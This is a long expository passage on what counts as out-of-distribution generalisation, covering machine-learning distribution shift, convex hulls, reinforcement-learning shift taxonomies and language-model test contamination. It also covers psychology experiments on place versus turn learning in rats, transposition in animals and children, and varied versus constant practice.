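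Ordinary generalisation is defined in terms of P, which nobody observes. The robot owner's 200 doors might be a sample of the doors in one town, of doors in daylight or of doors built since 1950. A modern door in the next town belongs to the last distribution but not the first. The robot does the same thing at that door however the 200 doors are described, but its success counts as out-of-distribution only if they are described as a sample of the doors in one town.

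Rare cases cause a similar difficulty. Suppose none of 1,000 training doors has a bolt. If 0.3% of the doors in P had bolts, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the first bolted door the robot meets might be an unusual member of P or an ordinary member of Q. "Out of distribution" strictly describes where a case came from, and two identical doors can come from different distributions.

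Researchers sometimes make the training and test distributions match. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original data behind MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST's creators shuffled the data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Reading an unfamiliar person's handwriting could have been a test of out-of-distribution generalisation, but the shuffling made it part of ordinary generalisation. Brunswik's complaint about unsampled situations applies here too, since someone has to decide what the mix should represent.

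### Inside and outside the data

One way to try to avoid these questions is to check whether each new case lies inside the *convex hull* of the training data. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. On a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points. Many people assume that learning systems do well inside the hull, where they interpolate, and badly outside it.

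Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation within the convex hull of the training data can't explain why machine-learning systems work, because new cases almost never fall inside the hull. A case inside the hull must lie between the lowest and highest training values on every measurement, though a case that meets this condition may still be outside the hull. Suppose there are 999 training cases and one new case from the same distribution. On any one measurement, the new case has a 2 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest or highest value, so it falls within the training range 99.8% of the time. If the measurements are independent, it falls within the range on all of 100 measurements 82% of the time. With 3,072 measurements, the number in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, it does so only 0.2% of the time.

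This calculation exaggerates the effect for real pictures, because their neighbouring pixels are far from independent. But Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found that test images usually lie outside the hull in real collections too. In this sense, even ordinary generalisation from P to P goes beyond the training data.

The hull also fails as a dividing line because data inside it can be out-of-distribution. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) cut connected regions out of the middle of 40 tabular datasets and used them as tests. The paper counts these tests as out-of-distribution because the training data surrounded the regions but included nothing from them. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy in the gaps than LightGBM, a strong method based on decision trees. Assuming smoothness helped here, much as assuming invariance can help when the clues change.

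One can reply that pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, such as in the position of an object or the direction of the light, and that the convex hull of the training data should be drawn in those terms. This may save the idea of interpolation, but it requires deciding which ways of varying matter. Goodman raised the same objection to similarity.

### Disputes over the term

Researchers disagree about what counts as out-of-distribution even when they know the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) includes both a familiar animal in an unfamiliar setting, such as a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and a new kind of animal, such as a fox shown to a system that knows only cats and dogs. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) reserves the term for concepts that were not among the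 training classes. Networks in that study responded differently to pictures of roads in India and Turkey, but the paper calls the difference between the two sets of pictures a shift within a class.

Researchers also use the same term for different things. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean a change in the relation between inputs and answers, including the appearance of new classes. Zhao uses it to mean a change in some hidden nuisance factor or mechanism while the task stays the same.

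One argument for the narrow use is practical. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, report Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville's view that only new classes matter, because a good classifier should handle new styles anyway. If so, a warning system that rejected every new style would needlessly reject inputs the classifier should handle. Rainey and colleagues reply that researchers are still trying to build classifiers that can do this.

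Their own experiment shows that networks can classify unfamiliar images more accurately than images that seem more familiar. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of object, with heavy random noise added. A detector then flagged any image that lay unusually far from the training images in a network's internal representation. In four networks that they examined closely, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the same kind of simulated images without the noise, yet the networks classified these images well. It flagged only 16% to 32% of comparable real radar images, which the networks classified less accurately.

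Some researchers instead label the cases a model gets wrong as out-of-distribution and the rest as in-distribution. This may be useful to an engineer who wants a warning before a mistake, but it makes the claim that models fail out of distribution true by definition. Explanations by similarity risk a similar circularity.

### Which part of the world changed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so there is more to change than inputs and answers. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that calling a test out-of-distribution indicates only that conditions differ between training and use, and leaves open what differs. They distinguish five components:

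- the state in which the agent starts
- the way its sensors present that state
- the way a computer carries out its policy, for instance with less numerical precision
- the way the world responds to its actions
- the way it receives rewards

On their account, a distributional shift requires a change in at least one of the processes that generate these things. If an obstacle moves one square at every step, the agent sees something different each time, but there is no shift. If the obstacle starts to move two squares at every step, there is a shift, because the world's response has changed. There is no shift when an agent reaches new places only because it has learned to act differently.

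Which of two methods is more robust out of distribution can depend on what changes after training. Wibowo and colleagues compared methods that had learned to control a simulated robot hand from camera images. One method, PIE-G, succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% after large changes of colour and 16% after large changes of camera position. Another, SGQN, succeeded about 89% of the time in training, 32% after the colour changes and 51% after the camera changes.

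Another of their examples shows that a shift may not appear in the agent's observations. An agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but somebody has mirrored the camera, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. The distribution of the proximal variable (what the camera shows) is unchanged, although "left" now means that the agent is on the right. A comparison of sensor readings would find no difference until the agent moved.

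Engineers can widen the training distribution P by randomly varying conditions during training, a method called domain randomisation. They still have to choose which conditions to vary.

### Models with vast or undisclosed training data

For large language models, even the training data may be unavailable. Zhao describes this data as a mixture of many sources and notes that outsiders can rarely say which distributions it covers. A model may look robust because a test resembles something in the mixture. The distribution in use also includes the prompt format and the scoring method, as well as the questions. Developers can change either the format or the scoring, and a model that does well with one judge may do worse with another.

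Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, face the same problem with models that handle both images and text. They conclude that no list of training classes can define the boundary, because these models learn from open-ended descriptions and many companies don't release their training data. They therefore call an object out-of-distribution if it is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form, and use other models to find such objects. Ten current models did noticeably worse on questions about these objects, although the objects belonged to common categories. But a half-hidden chair at the edge of a photograph may be hard to recognise however many such chairs a model has seen. The result therefore shows that the models do worse on such objects, but doesn't establish that the objects were missing from training.

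A narrower question is whether a model's training data included a particular test. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can make recall look like generalisation. Anyone with access to the data can search for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but this will miss paraphrases and translations.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, proposed a check that works without access to the training data. It requires a test whose questions could have been published in any order, and access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. If the model has never seen the published file, the published order is no more likely than any random order to receive the highest probability, so the chance that it ranks above 99 random orders is 1 in 100. The check can give strong evidence that a model has seen the file, but it can't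 show that a model hasn't seen the questions, because it may have seen them separately or in another order.

Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, much as Logan and Klapp switched to new letters in their test of alphabet arithmetic. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model memorised answers to the old ones. A slightly lower score shows that it isn't just reciting answers. But even when a contamination test shows that a question is new, the question may still come from a distribution that the model's training covered thoroughly.

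### New to the system or new to its developers

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes judging whether a situation is new to a system's developers as well as to the system itself. Suppose an engineer expects a robot to meet doors with knobs and writes a special routine for them. The first knob is new to the robot, but the engineer deserves the credit if the robot opens the door. Chollet calls generalisation *system-centric* if the situation is new to the system, and *developer-aware* if it is also new to the developers.

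He combines this with a scale of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. *Local generalisation* means handling new cases from a known distribution, for a task the developers had in mind. *Broad generalisation* means handling a wide range of related tasks, including situations nobody foresaw, as when a household robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. *Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

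Generalisation from P to P is local on Chollet's scale, but a change from P to Q does not always move a system up the scale. A new mix of familiar handles, for example, changes the distribution but requires only what the engineer foresaw. Chollet's scale therefore accounts for what the engineer foresaw, which the statistical definition leaves out, but it does not measure how far apart two tasks are.

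A definition based on what a system's developers have encountered or prepared for is also difficult to apply to language models, because nobody can list all of those things. Chollet built a collection of puzzles with coloured grids and kept some of them private, so that developers could not design a system around them. But once a kind of puzzle becomes well known, developers can train on thousands of similar ones. The private puzzles are then new only as individual cases of a task the developers have already prepared for.

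The same distinction applies when a model solves a mathematical problem that was open when its developers collected the training data. Neither the model nor its developers had seen the solution, so contamination can't explain the model's success. But if the developers had trained the model extensively to prove theorems, that kind of task was familiar to both.

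## Place, turn and relation tests of what was learned

Suppose a rat has learned to run a maze to food. One observer describes this proximally, as learning a series of movements (left, right, right), and another describes it distally, as learning where the food is. The same turns led to the same place on every training run, so no analysis of those runs can show which description is correct. Experimenters therefore change the maze and see whether the rat makes the same turns or goes to the same place.

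### Two definitions of an expectation

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, admit that Tolman's earlier wording made his theory of expectations hard to distinguish from stimulus-response theories such as Hull's. They take that wording to imply that a rat expects food at location L if it runs down its training path when it is hungry and back on that path. A stimulus-response theorist would define a tendency to take the path in the same way, so the two sides would disagree only about words.

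In their new definition, the trained path is blocked and other paths lead away from it, one of them pointing straight at L. The rat counts as expecting food at L if it runs down that one. Under this definition, showing that a rat has learned where the food is requires what most psychologists would call a transfer test, because the rat has to take a path it has never used.

Tolman and colleagues defend this by comparing the rat to a person who reads and believes the sign "There is bread in the kitchen." This belief can lead to different movements. A hungry person upstairs would go down, one in the garden would come in, and one who had just eaten would stay put. Someone who knew the kitchen only as the end of certain familiar routes would not know how to get there if all of those routes were closed.

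Tolman and colleagues ran their experiment to find out whether this definition applied to any rats.

### The short-cut experiment

The experimenters used 56 female rats from two strains that Robert Tryon had bred, one for making few errors in mazes and the other for making many. Each rat crossed a round table, went through a walled alley, and then turned left, right and right again to reach the food. After five full runs, the experimenters made the alley a dead end, removed the food and the rest of the route, and added 18 paths that fanned out from the table. Twelve of these were six feet long and lay 10 degrees apart. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

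Three rats chose no path within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, compared with the four or five expected by chance. Only 9% took path 9 or 10, the two closest to the blocked alley, although rats that had merely learned to set off in the trained direction should have favoured them. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned "to orient towards the physical location of the goal".

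The other 34 rats did not take the short cut, which Tolman and colleagues attributed to too little training. They describe these rats' choices as random, but nine took path 1, at the far right, about twice as many as chance would predict. The scoring may also have raised the count for path 6. Six of the 18 paths, all leading away from the food, were only two feet long because the room was too small. When a rat chose one of these, the experimenters ignored that choice and recorded the rat's next one. Duvelle and Grieves (2026) point out in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* that this biased the recorded choices towards the food's side of the maze.

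### The lamp

The only light in the room was a desk lamp six inches behind the food box, and it stayed there during the test. The rats might therefore have learned to run towards the lamp without learning either the turns or the food's location.

Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. On the last stretch of the trained route, the rats had faced the lamp head-on, but on path 6 its light came from 50 degrees to one side. If the rats had chosen path 6 because the light looked similar enough, they should have taken paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, nearly as often. Only five rats took either of those paths. Tolman and colleagues thought the rats had used the lamp as a landmark to work out where the food had been.

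The argument about paths 5 and 7 also counts against Tolman and colleagues' own explanation, because a rat with a slightly inaccurate idea of the food's location should often have chosen a path 10 degrees to either side. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022), Gentry, Brown and Kaplan raised this objection in 1947, after repeating the experiment with almost the same maze and procedure. In their version, 37.5% of the rats took path 9 or 10, and none took path 6. Moving the lamp to the other side, fitting a brighter bulb or adding nine training runs didn't send the rats to path 6, although Tolman and colleagues had expected more training to help.

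Duvelle and Grieves found 47 experiments with this kind of maze in 13 studies, including the original. The short cut was the favourite, at a rate above chance, in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% the favourite was a path next to the trained one, and in 26% there was no clear favourite. No later study found as strong and specific a preference for the short cut as the original did. Nobody has yet explained the original result. The lamp is probably not the explanation, because rats in the close replications didn't run towards it either.

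People seem to rely on the lamp more than rats do. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), 60 people walked through a virtual version of the maze. By Kim's count, 4 of the 20 people who saw a light above the goal throughout took path 6. Of the 20 who had only diffuse light, 1 took path 6, and 7 took path 9 or 10. These numbers are small, but people in the three experiments of *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* also either followed the learned route or headed for the light.

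After the test, Wilson and Wilson asked participants to point towards the goal. Duvelle and Grieves report that the group with the fixed light, which took the short cut most often, pointed no more accurately than the others. Under the second definition, most participants did not expect the goal to be where it was, although they could point to it. Failing the short-cut test is therefore poor evidence that someone hasn't learned the place.

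A preference for the neighbouring paths is also hard to interpret. It might come from a habit of setting off in the trained direction, but David Olton objected in 1979 that an animal that knew the maze well might sensibly choose those paths to rejoin the old route beyond the block. Duvelle and Grieves checked this across the experiments and found no preference for whichever neighbouring path was more likely to meet the old route. Gentry and his colleagues had found that even untrained rats tend to choose the paths next to the alley, so part of the preference isn't a result of training, and an experimenter without untrained rats for comparison could easily have mistaken it for learning.

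The short cut is therefore weak evidence against Kendler's view that asking what an animal learned is a blind alley, and a simpler maze provides better evidence.

### Place and turn in the plus maze

In their second 1946 paper, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a plus-shaped maze. Goodman describes their two tasks and a third that Blodgett and McCutchan added in 1948. The compass points in the table are examples, and the last row gives the later form of the probe.

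| Task | Start | Food | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place task | North or south | Always west | The place, but not the turn |
| Turn task | North or south | West from the north, east from the south | The turn (right), but not the place |
| Dual-solution task, training | Always north | Always west | Both |
| Dual-solution task, probe | South | None needed | A right turn now leads east, away from the old place |

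When Tolman and his colleagues compared the first two tasks, the rats learned the place task much faster. The researchers concluded that rats can learn either, but that orienting towards the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than learning to turn right. This shows which task is easier when only one solution works, but not what a rat learns when both work, as they do on most ordinary routes. The dual-solution task was designed to test that.

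Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats in plain surroundings with a single landmark, a reflective disc ten inches across. For the probe, they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Most of the rats ignored it and made the same turn as before, which suggested that turn learning was stronger than place learning. But as Goodman points out, even a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run towards it, so this version has the same weakness as the one with the lamp. Later experimenters put several objects around the maze and, for the probe, left them in place and started the rat from the opposite arm.

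Other laboratories ran similar experiments for about a decade, and some found place learning stronger while others found turn learning stronger. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the experiments and concluded that the results depended mainly on which cues were available. Rats usually learned the place task faster and went to the old place in the probe when there was plenty to see around the maze, but they usually did better with turns in bare surroundings. Restle wrote that there is "nothing in the nature of a rat" that makes it a place learner or a turn learner, and he thought further attempts to prove otherwise would be fruitless.

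Goodman's review lists other influences on whether rats learn places or turns. Rats learn places faster when trials are 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but learn turns faster with the longer gap. Stress favours turn learning. Adding objects around the maze slows learning in the turn task, perhaps because rats keep returning to where they last found food. So an experimenter who knows only the route and the reward can't predict what a rat will learn, because the same right turn to the same arm may produce different learning in a bare room and a furnished one.

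"Place" is also a broad label. Ritchie, who co-wrote the 1946 papers, discovered a year later that rats in a plus maze were orienting towards their home cages, which stood in a fixed position in the room. Duvelle and Grieves quote his remark that the change after he removed the cages "was astounding". A rat that passes the place test may know how the room is laid out, or it may be following the smell and noise of other rats.

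### How the answer changes with training

In the dual-solution task, whether the same rat relies on place or turn can change with further training. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes an experiment that he and James McGaugh published in 1996. They trained rats for seven days to go from one starting arm to one food arm, then gave them a probe trial from the opposite arm. After seven more days of training, they gave a second probe on day 16.

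Before each probe, some rats received an injection of lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly shuts down the part of the brain it reaches. The injection went into either the hippocampus or the caudate-putamen, a structure deep in the forebrain. Other rats received an injection without the drug.

| Injection | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, either region | Mostly place | Mostly turn |
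| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No longer place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate-putamen | Place | Place |

The first row shows control shifting from place to turn as training continues. The bottom right-hand cell shows that the rats hadn't forgotten the place, because they went back to where the food had been when the caudate-putamen was inactivated on day 16. An ordinary probe that day would have classified them as turn learners, which correctly describes what they would do but not everything they knew.

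Packard later sped up or prevented the shift by injecting glutamate, which carries signals between nerve cells, after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus still mostly went to the place on day 16, and rats injected in the caudate-putamen already mostly made the turn on day 8. He argues that the old dispute was partly misguided because each side wanted one theory to cover all learning, while the brain has at least two systems that learn different things from the same runs.

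The shift from place to turn is common but not universal. In water mazes, where rats swim to a hidden platform, some studies have found no initial preference, and others have found a shift from turn to place. Goodman suggests the stress of swimming may be one reason. He also cites a study in which rats that had to solve a memory problem during training never made the shift.

### Choosing the larger

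A similar question arises about sizes. Suppose an animal learns to choose a square of 160 square centimetres over one of 100. It may have learned to choose that particular square or to choose the larger one. Experimenters can test this by offering it the 160 square with a new one of 256. Animals often choose the new square, even though all their many rewards came from choosing the 160 square. Psychologists call this *transposition*, after the way a tune stays the same in a new key. Gestalt psychologists considered it conclusive evidence that animals respond to relations.

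Kenneth Spence showed that an animal could do this without responding to any relation. Kuenne (1946), in *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior*, sets out his theory. Reward makes the animal tend to approach one size, and lack of reward makes it tend to avoid the other. Both tendencies spread to other sizes and weaken with distance:

approach = A · exp(−c · x^d)

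avoidance = B · exp(−k · x^d)

x is the distance from the rewarded size in the first formula and from the unrewarded size in the second. Spence measured these distances in ratios, so 100 is as far from 160 as 160 is from 256. A and B are the heights of the two curves, c and k set how fast they fall, and d sets their shape. The animal chooses the square for which approach minus avoidance is greater.

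Suppose A is 10, B is 7, d is 2 and both curves are bell-shaped. If each tendency falls to 80% of its peak one step away, it falls to 41% two steps away and 13% three steps away.

| Size (sq. cm) | Approach | Avoidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 4.1 | 5.6 | −1.5 |
| 100 (unrewarded) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 160 (rewarded) | 10.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 256 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 410 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
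| 655 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Between 160 and 256, the animal will choose 256, because its value is 5.1 and that of 160 is 4.4. The larger square is less attractive in itself, but it is further from the one that was never rewarded. The animal will also choose 100 over 62. The calculation uses only the separate sizes, although the animal seems to be following the rule "take the larger" in both choices. Between 256 and 410, it will choose 256, the smaller. With still larger squares, both values are close to zero, and it should choose more or less at random.

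If d is 1, the curves have a sharp peak, as in Shepard's law, and no values of the other parameters predict that the animal will choose the larger square in both neighbouring pairs (256 with 160, and 100 with 62).

Both theories therefore predict the same choice for a neighbouring pair, but a test with a distant pair can separate them. The rule "take the larger" works at any size, while Spence's two tendencies fade as the sizes get further from those used in training.

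### Near and far tests with children

Kuenne thought Spence's theory would fit young children as well as animals, but that older children would instead use words such as "bigger" to choose. She taught 44 children, with mental ages from three to six, to choose the smaller of two white squares, measuring 37.8 and 68.0 square inches. The correct square lay on a box with a toy inside. The near test used squares of 21.0 and 37.8 square inches, one step down in size, and the far test used squares of 2.0 and 3.6 square inches, five steps down. Every child took both tests, with ten trials in each, and half took the far test first.

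The table shows how many children chose the smaller square at least nine times out of ten.

| Mental age | Children | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Four | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Five | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Six | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In the near test, almost all the children seemed to have learned the same thing. They differed widely in the far test, where the youngest chose the smaller square only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Kuenne rewarded every choice in both tests, but learning during the tests can't explain the difference, because the pattern was similar on the first trial alone.

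The children's statements fit her explanation. Seventeen stated the rule without prompting during the experiment (for instance, that the toy was always in the little one), and all 17 passed the far test. Another 14 stated it only when she questioned them at the end, and 6 of these passed. The remaining 13 never stated it and none of them passed, although most had talked about "big" and "little" blocks. Three children failed the far test and a few seconds later correctly explained the rule, apparently without noticing the discrepancy.

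This doesn't establish that words made the difference. The children who stated the rule were mostly the older ones, and they may have been able to state it because they had already grasped the relation. An experimenter could test whether words help by teaching them to some three-year-olds but not others before the training.

Rats behave more like the younger children. Ardila (1974), in *The Effects of Time, Distance, and Type of Discrimination on Transposition*, trained 80 rats to choose the larger of two rings or the darker of two cards. Immediately after training, 17 of 20 rats transposed to a near pair, but only 8 of 20 to a far one. Among other rats tested a day later, 18 of 20 transposed to the near pair and 13 of 20 to the far one.

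Ardila considers this support for Spence, but notes that a rival theory predicts the same decline. In that theory, an animal judges each size by its ratio to a running average of the sizes it has seen. If the average during training was 130, the rewarded square of 160 had a ratio of 1.23. Suppose the average rises to 175 when the animal sees squares of 160 and 256. Their ratios are then 0.91 and 1.46, and the animal chooses the larger square because 1.46 is closer to 1.23. With squares of 410 and 655, the average may lag behind at 340. The ratios are then 1.21 and 1.93, so the animal chooses the smaller square. In this theory, the animal responds to a relation, but transposition fails when the test sizes are far from the training sizes.

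### What a probe can settle

In 1954 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed using such experiments to define what an animal has learned. In *Operational Delineation of "What Is Learned" via the Transposition Experiment*, he used "transposition" broadly, to cover mazes and finger movements as well as sizes. If two descriptions of a habit fit the training equally well, the experimenter should change the situation so that they predict different behaviour, and accept the one that matches what the animal does. Under this proposal, the question of what was learned has an answer whenever some test could separate the possible answers, which is most of what Kendler's opponents wanted.

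A single probe rarely separates all the possible accounts of what a rat has learned. Whyte, in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, considers direction as a third possibility beside place and turn. A rat trained from the north arm with food in the west arm may have learned to turn right, to head west or to go to the place where the food was. Starting it from the south separates turning right from the other two. To separate direction from place, an experimenter could return to the north start and slide the whole maze west. If each arm is one metre long, a shift of two metres puts the end of the east arm where the food used to be.

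| What the rat learned | Start from the south | Start from the north, maze moved two metres west |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | East | West |
| Head west | West | West |
| Go to the food's old place | West | East |

The two probes together also meet both conditions for distal focus, because the first changes the movement but keeps the place, and the second changes where the place lies in the maze. A rat that passes both may still be heading for its home cage. An experimenter who thinks of this possibility can test it by moving the cages.

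Sometimes no test of a given kind can distinguish between two descriptions of what was learned. Kuenne's six-year-olds may have compared the two squares, or they may have found a square more attractive the smaller it was. Both descriptions predict that a child will choose the smaller square in any pair, however much the sizes differ from those used in training. To distinguish between them, an experimenter would have to show one square at a time and measure how readily the child chooses it.

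A probe is most informative when it rules out a description of what was learned. If rats go west from a southern start, for example, they have not merely learned to turn right. But this conclusion applies to the rats as a group, at that stage of training and in that room. In the first short-cut experiment, chance alone would have sent four or five rats down path 6, and nobody can tell which of the 19 rats that took it those were. Packard and McGaugh's test supported one conclusion on day 8 and another on day 16. Testing the same animal repeatedly would help with both problems, but the animal may also learn from each test. A rat that finds no food at the old place may go somewhere else next time.

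## Constant and varied training

Varied training can separate variables while the learner is still getting feedback, whereas a probe test separates them after training. Suppose a child has to pull lever handles down and turn knobs, and most of the levers she meets are brass and most of the knobs are steel. She could choose the movement by shape or by colour, but only shape determines which movement works. The table gives 100 attempts in each of three houses. Shape and colour agree when a lever is brass or a knob is steel.

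| Shape and colour agree | Brass lever | Steel knob | Steel lever | Brass knob | Success going by shape | Success going by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Usually | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Half the time | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 50% |

In the first house both cues work every time, so we couldn't tell from her attempts which one she uses. In the second, going by colour fails ten times in a hundred, which may or may not be often enough to make her change. In the third, going by colour is no better than guessing. Practice on a single brass lever is more ambiguous than any of these, because pulling down on anything attached to a door would also work every time. Rats that always start from the same arm of a plus maze are in a similar position, because the same turn always takes them to the same place.

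This affects what counts as transfer. If the child learned in the third house, a green lever is another example of what she learned, because colour had already proved irrelevant there. If she learned in the first house and then uses a green lever, an observer can't tell whether she had already learned about levers in general or has extended a habit she formed with brass ones.

### Constant in one respect

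Even constant training involves some variation, because no situation recurs exactly. *Visual control during climbing* calls one source of this variation intrinsic, meaning that people's movements differ from one repetition to the next even when the practice condition stays the same, like the throws in Schmidt and Young's 30-metre example.

Varied training still leaves most things fixed. A child who throws from two distances usually throws the same beanbag at the same target in the same room, and a heavier beanbag would be as new to her as to a child who had thrown from one distance. The third house separates shape from colour, but if all its levers are on doors that open inwards, it doesn't separate lever handles from inward-opening doors. "Constant" and "varied" therefore need a variable after them, as in "constant in distance".

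### Beanbags and schemas

In the best-known comparison, *Specific and varied practice of motor skill*, Kerr and Booth (1978) tested 64 children at the beginning and end of a 12-week physical education programme. Some of the eight-year-olds practised four blocks of four throws from three feet. Others threw two blocks from two feet and two blocks from four feet. All of them took the final test at three feet. For the twelve-year-olds, every distance was a foot longer.

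According to Gorman's *Introduction*, a survey of research on varied training, the children wore blindfolds while throwing and then looked to see where the beanbag had landed. In both age groups, the varied group, which had never practised the test distance, did better than the constant group, which had practised only that distance. The difference was larger among the younger children. In the usual terms, the test measured retention for the constant group and transfer for the varied group.

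Richard Schmidt's *schema theory* (1975) predicts a benefit from varied practice. Schmidt proposed that people have a general motor program for each class of movements, such as underhand throws, and learn a rule, or schema, for adjusting it to the task through practice. Suppose a two-foot throw takes 10 units of force and a four-foot throw takes 14. A straight line through those points gives 12 units for three feet and 16 for five. A child who has thrown only from three feet has one point, and any number of lines pass through it. Her misses add a few more points, but they are so close together that a small error in judging force would greatly change the line's slope.

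The theory explains how the varied group could throw three feet without practising that distance. It explains less easily why they did better than children who had practised exactly that throw, since a rule can at best give the 12 units that those children already knew.

That part of the result has not been replicated consistently. In 2018 Willey and Liu had one group of adults throw beanbags from seven feet and another from five and nine feet, in 20 sessions of 60 throws. The varied group did no better than the constant group at seven feet, although it did better at distances new to both groups. The results may differ from Kerr and Booth's because of the participants' age or the amount of practice, since people have much less left to learn about a distance after 1,200 throws than after 16.

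A 1995 experiment supports Kerr and Booth's finding. People who practised with a tennis racket on only 32 of 128 trials, and with squash, badminton and short-tennis rackets on the rest, later used the tennis racket better than people who had practised with it on all 128. Gorman notes that few researchers test varied groups on the task the constant group practised, and that it is unclear whether they find the design too risky or don't publish the failures.

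### One story or two

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak made a similar comparison with ideas in 1983. They gave people a puzzle about a patient with a tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Before trying the puzzle, people read a story with the same solution, such as one about a general who sends parts of an army along different roads to attack a fortress together. Some also read a second story, about firefighters who surround a fire and spray it from all sides.

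Many people who were given one story did not think of using it until the experimenters hinted that it might help. More people solved the puzzle unprompted after comparing two stories, and those who had described the idea the stories shared well did best. Bransford and Schwartz cite the work as evidence that meeting a concept in several contexts can increase transfer.

The cue table suggests why. Someone who reads only the army story sees the solution alongside soldiers, roads and a fortress, and could take it for a military tactic. The fire story presents the solution without any of these. But people who read both stories also see the solution twice, so a fair comparison would need a group that read the army story twice. People who can describe a shared idea well may also be better at solving puzzles.

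### Four kinds of variability

Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed more than 150 studies in fields from language learning to computer science. In the tennis examples that Cosmos' *The variation advantage* gives, the kinds of variability they distinguish are:

- number, such as how many places on the court a player aims at
- heterogeneity, or how much those places differ
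- situational diversity, such as playing different opponents on different courts
- scheduling, or the order and spacing of practice

Raviv says researchers have never directly compared the four types of variability, so nobody knows which is most effective (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *The role of variability*, 2022).

Findings differ even among studies that look at the same kind of variation, the number of different examples. In a 2019 study, people learned ten categories of rock from either three examples of each, repeated many times, or nine examples of each, repeated less often. Those who saw nine examples classified new rocks better. But in a 1997 study by DeLosh and colleagues, people learned to match one quantity to another from 8, 20 or 50 different pairs, and the groups did equally well on new cases.

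A recent study reversed the classic result on heterogeneity. In 1968 Posner and Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots that were distorted versions of a few originals, and those trained on the more distorted patterns did better with new, highly distorted ones. But everyone trained until they reached a set standard, so people with harder patterns tended to get more practice. In 2024 Hu and Nosofsky gave their two groups the same number of trials, and the group trained on the less distorted patterns did better on every kind of new pattern. They also used random dots as originals, whereas Posner and Keele had used shapes such as a triangle or the letter M, so the amount of practice may not fully explain why the results differed.

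Situational diversity can hinder beginners. In *Diversity of narrative context disrupts the early stage of learning*, Hulme, Begum and colleagues (2023) found that more diverse stories initially hindered adults who were learning new words from them.

The scheduling of practice has the strongest support from pooled studies. *Blocked* practice finishes one version of a task before starting the next, while *random* practice mixes the versions. The meta-analysis *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* found that random practice helps people retain motor skills. Another, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*, combined 34 studies and found that random practice improved transfer by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The average benefit was 0.75 in laboratories and 0.34 in applied settings, such as sports lessons, where it was not statistically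 significant.

These results don't show that variety itself helps, because blocked and random groups practise the same versions equally often. *Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making* makes this point in reply to a review that had treated random practice as more variable. It also complicates comparisons with constant training, because if a varied group switches distance at random, its advantage may come from having to work out each throw afresh rather than from practising at two distances.

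Several recent studies of movement found no advantage for varied training. *Relationship between skill training and skill transfer* compared three ways of training a two-handed task. The hypothesis was that the most variable training would transfer to both test tasks and constant training only to the nearer one, but the data favoured the absence of this pattern. Caballero, Barbado and colleagues (2024), in *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning*, gave 65 people two weeks of throwing practice with either no added variability or one of three levels of it, and concluded that more variability is not better. In *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training*, surgical trainees on a keyhole-surgery simulator did benefit from variable practice, but the comparison group chose its own practice, so the study did not compare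 variable training with constant training.

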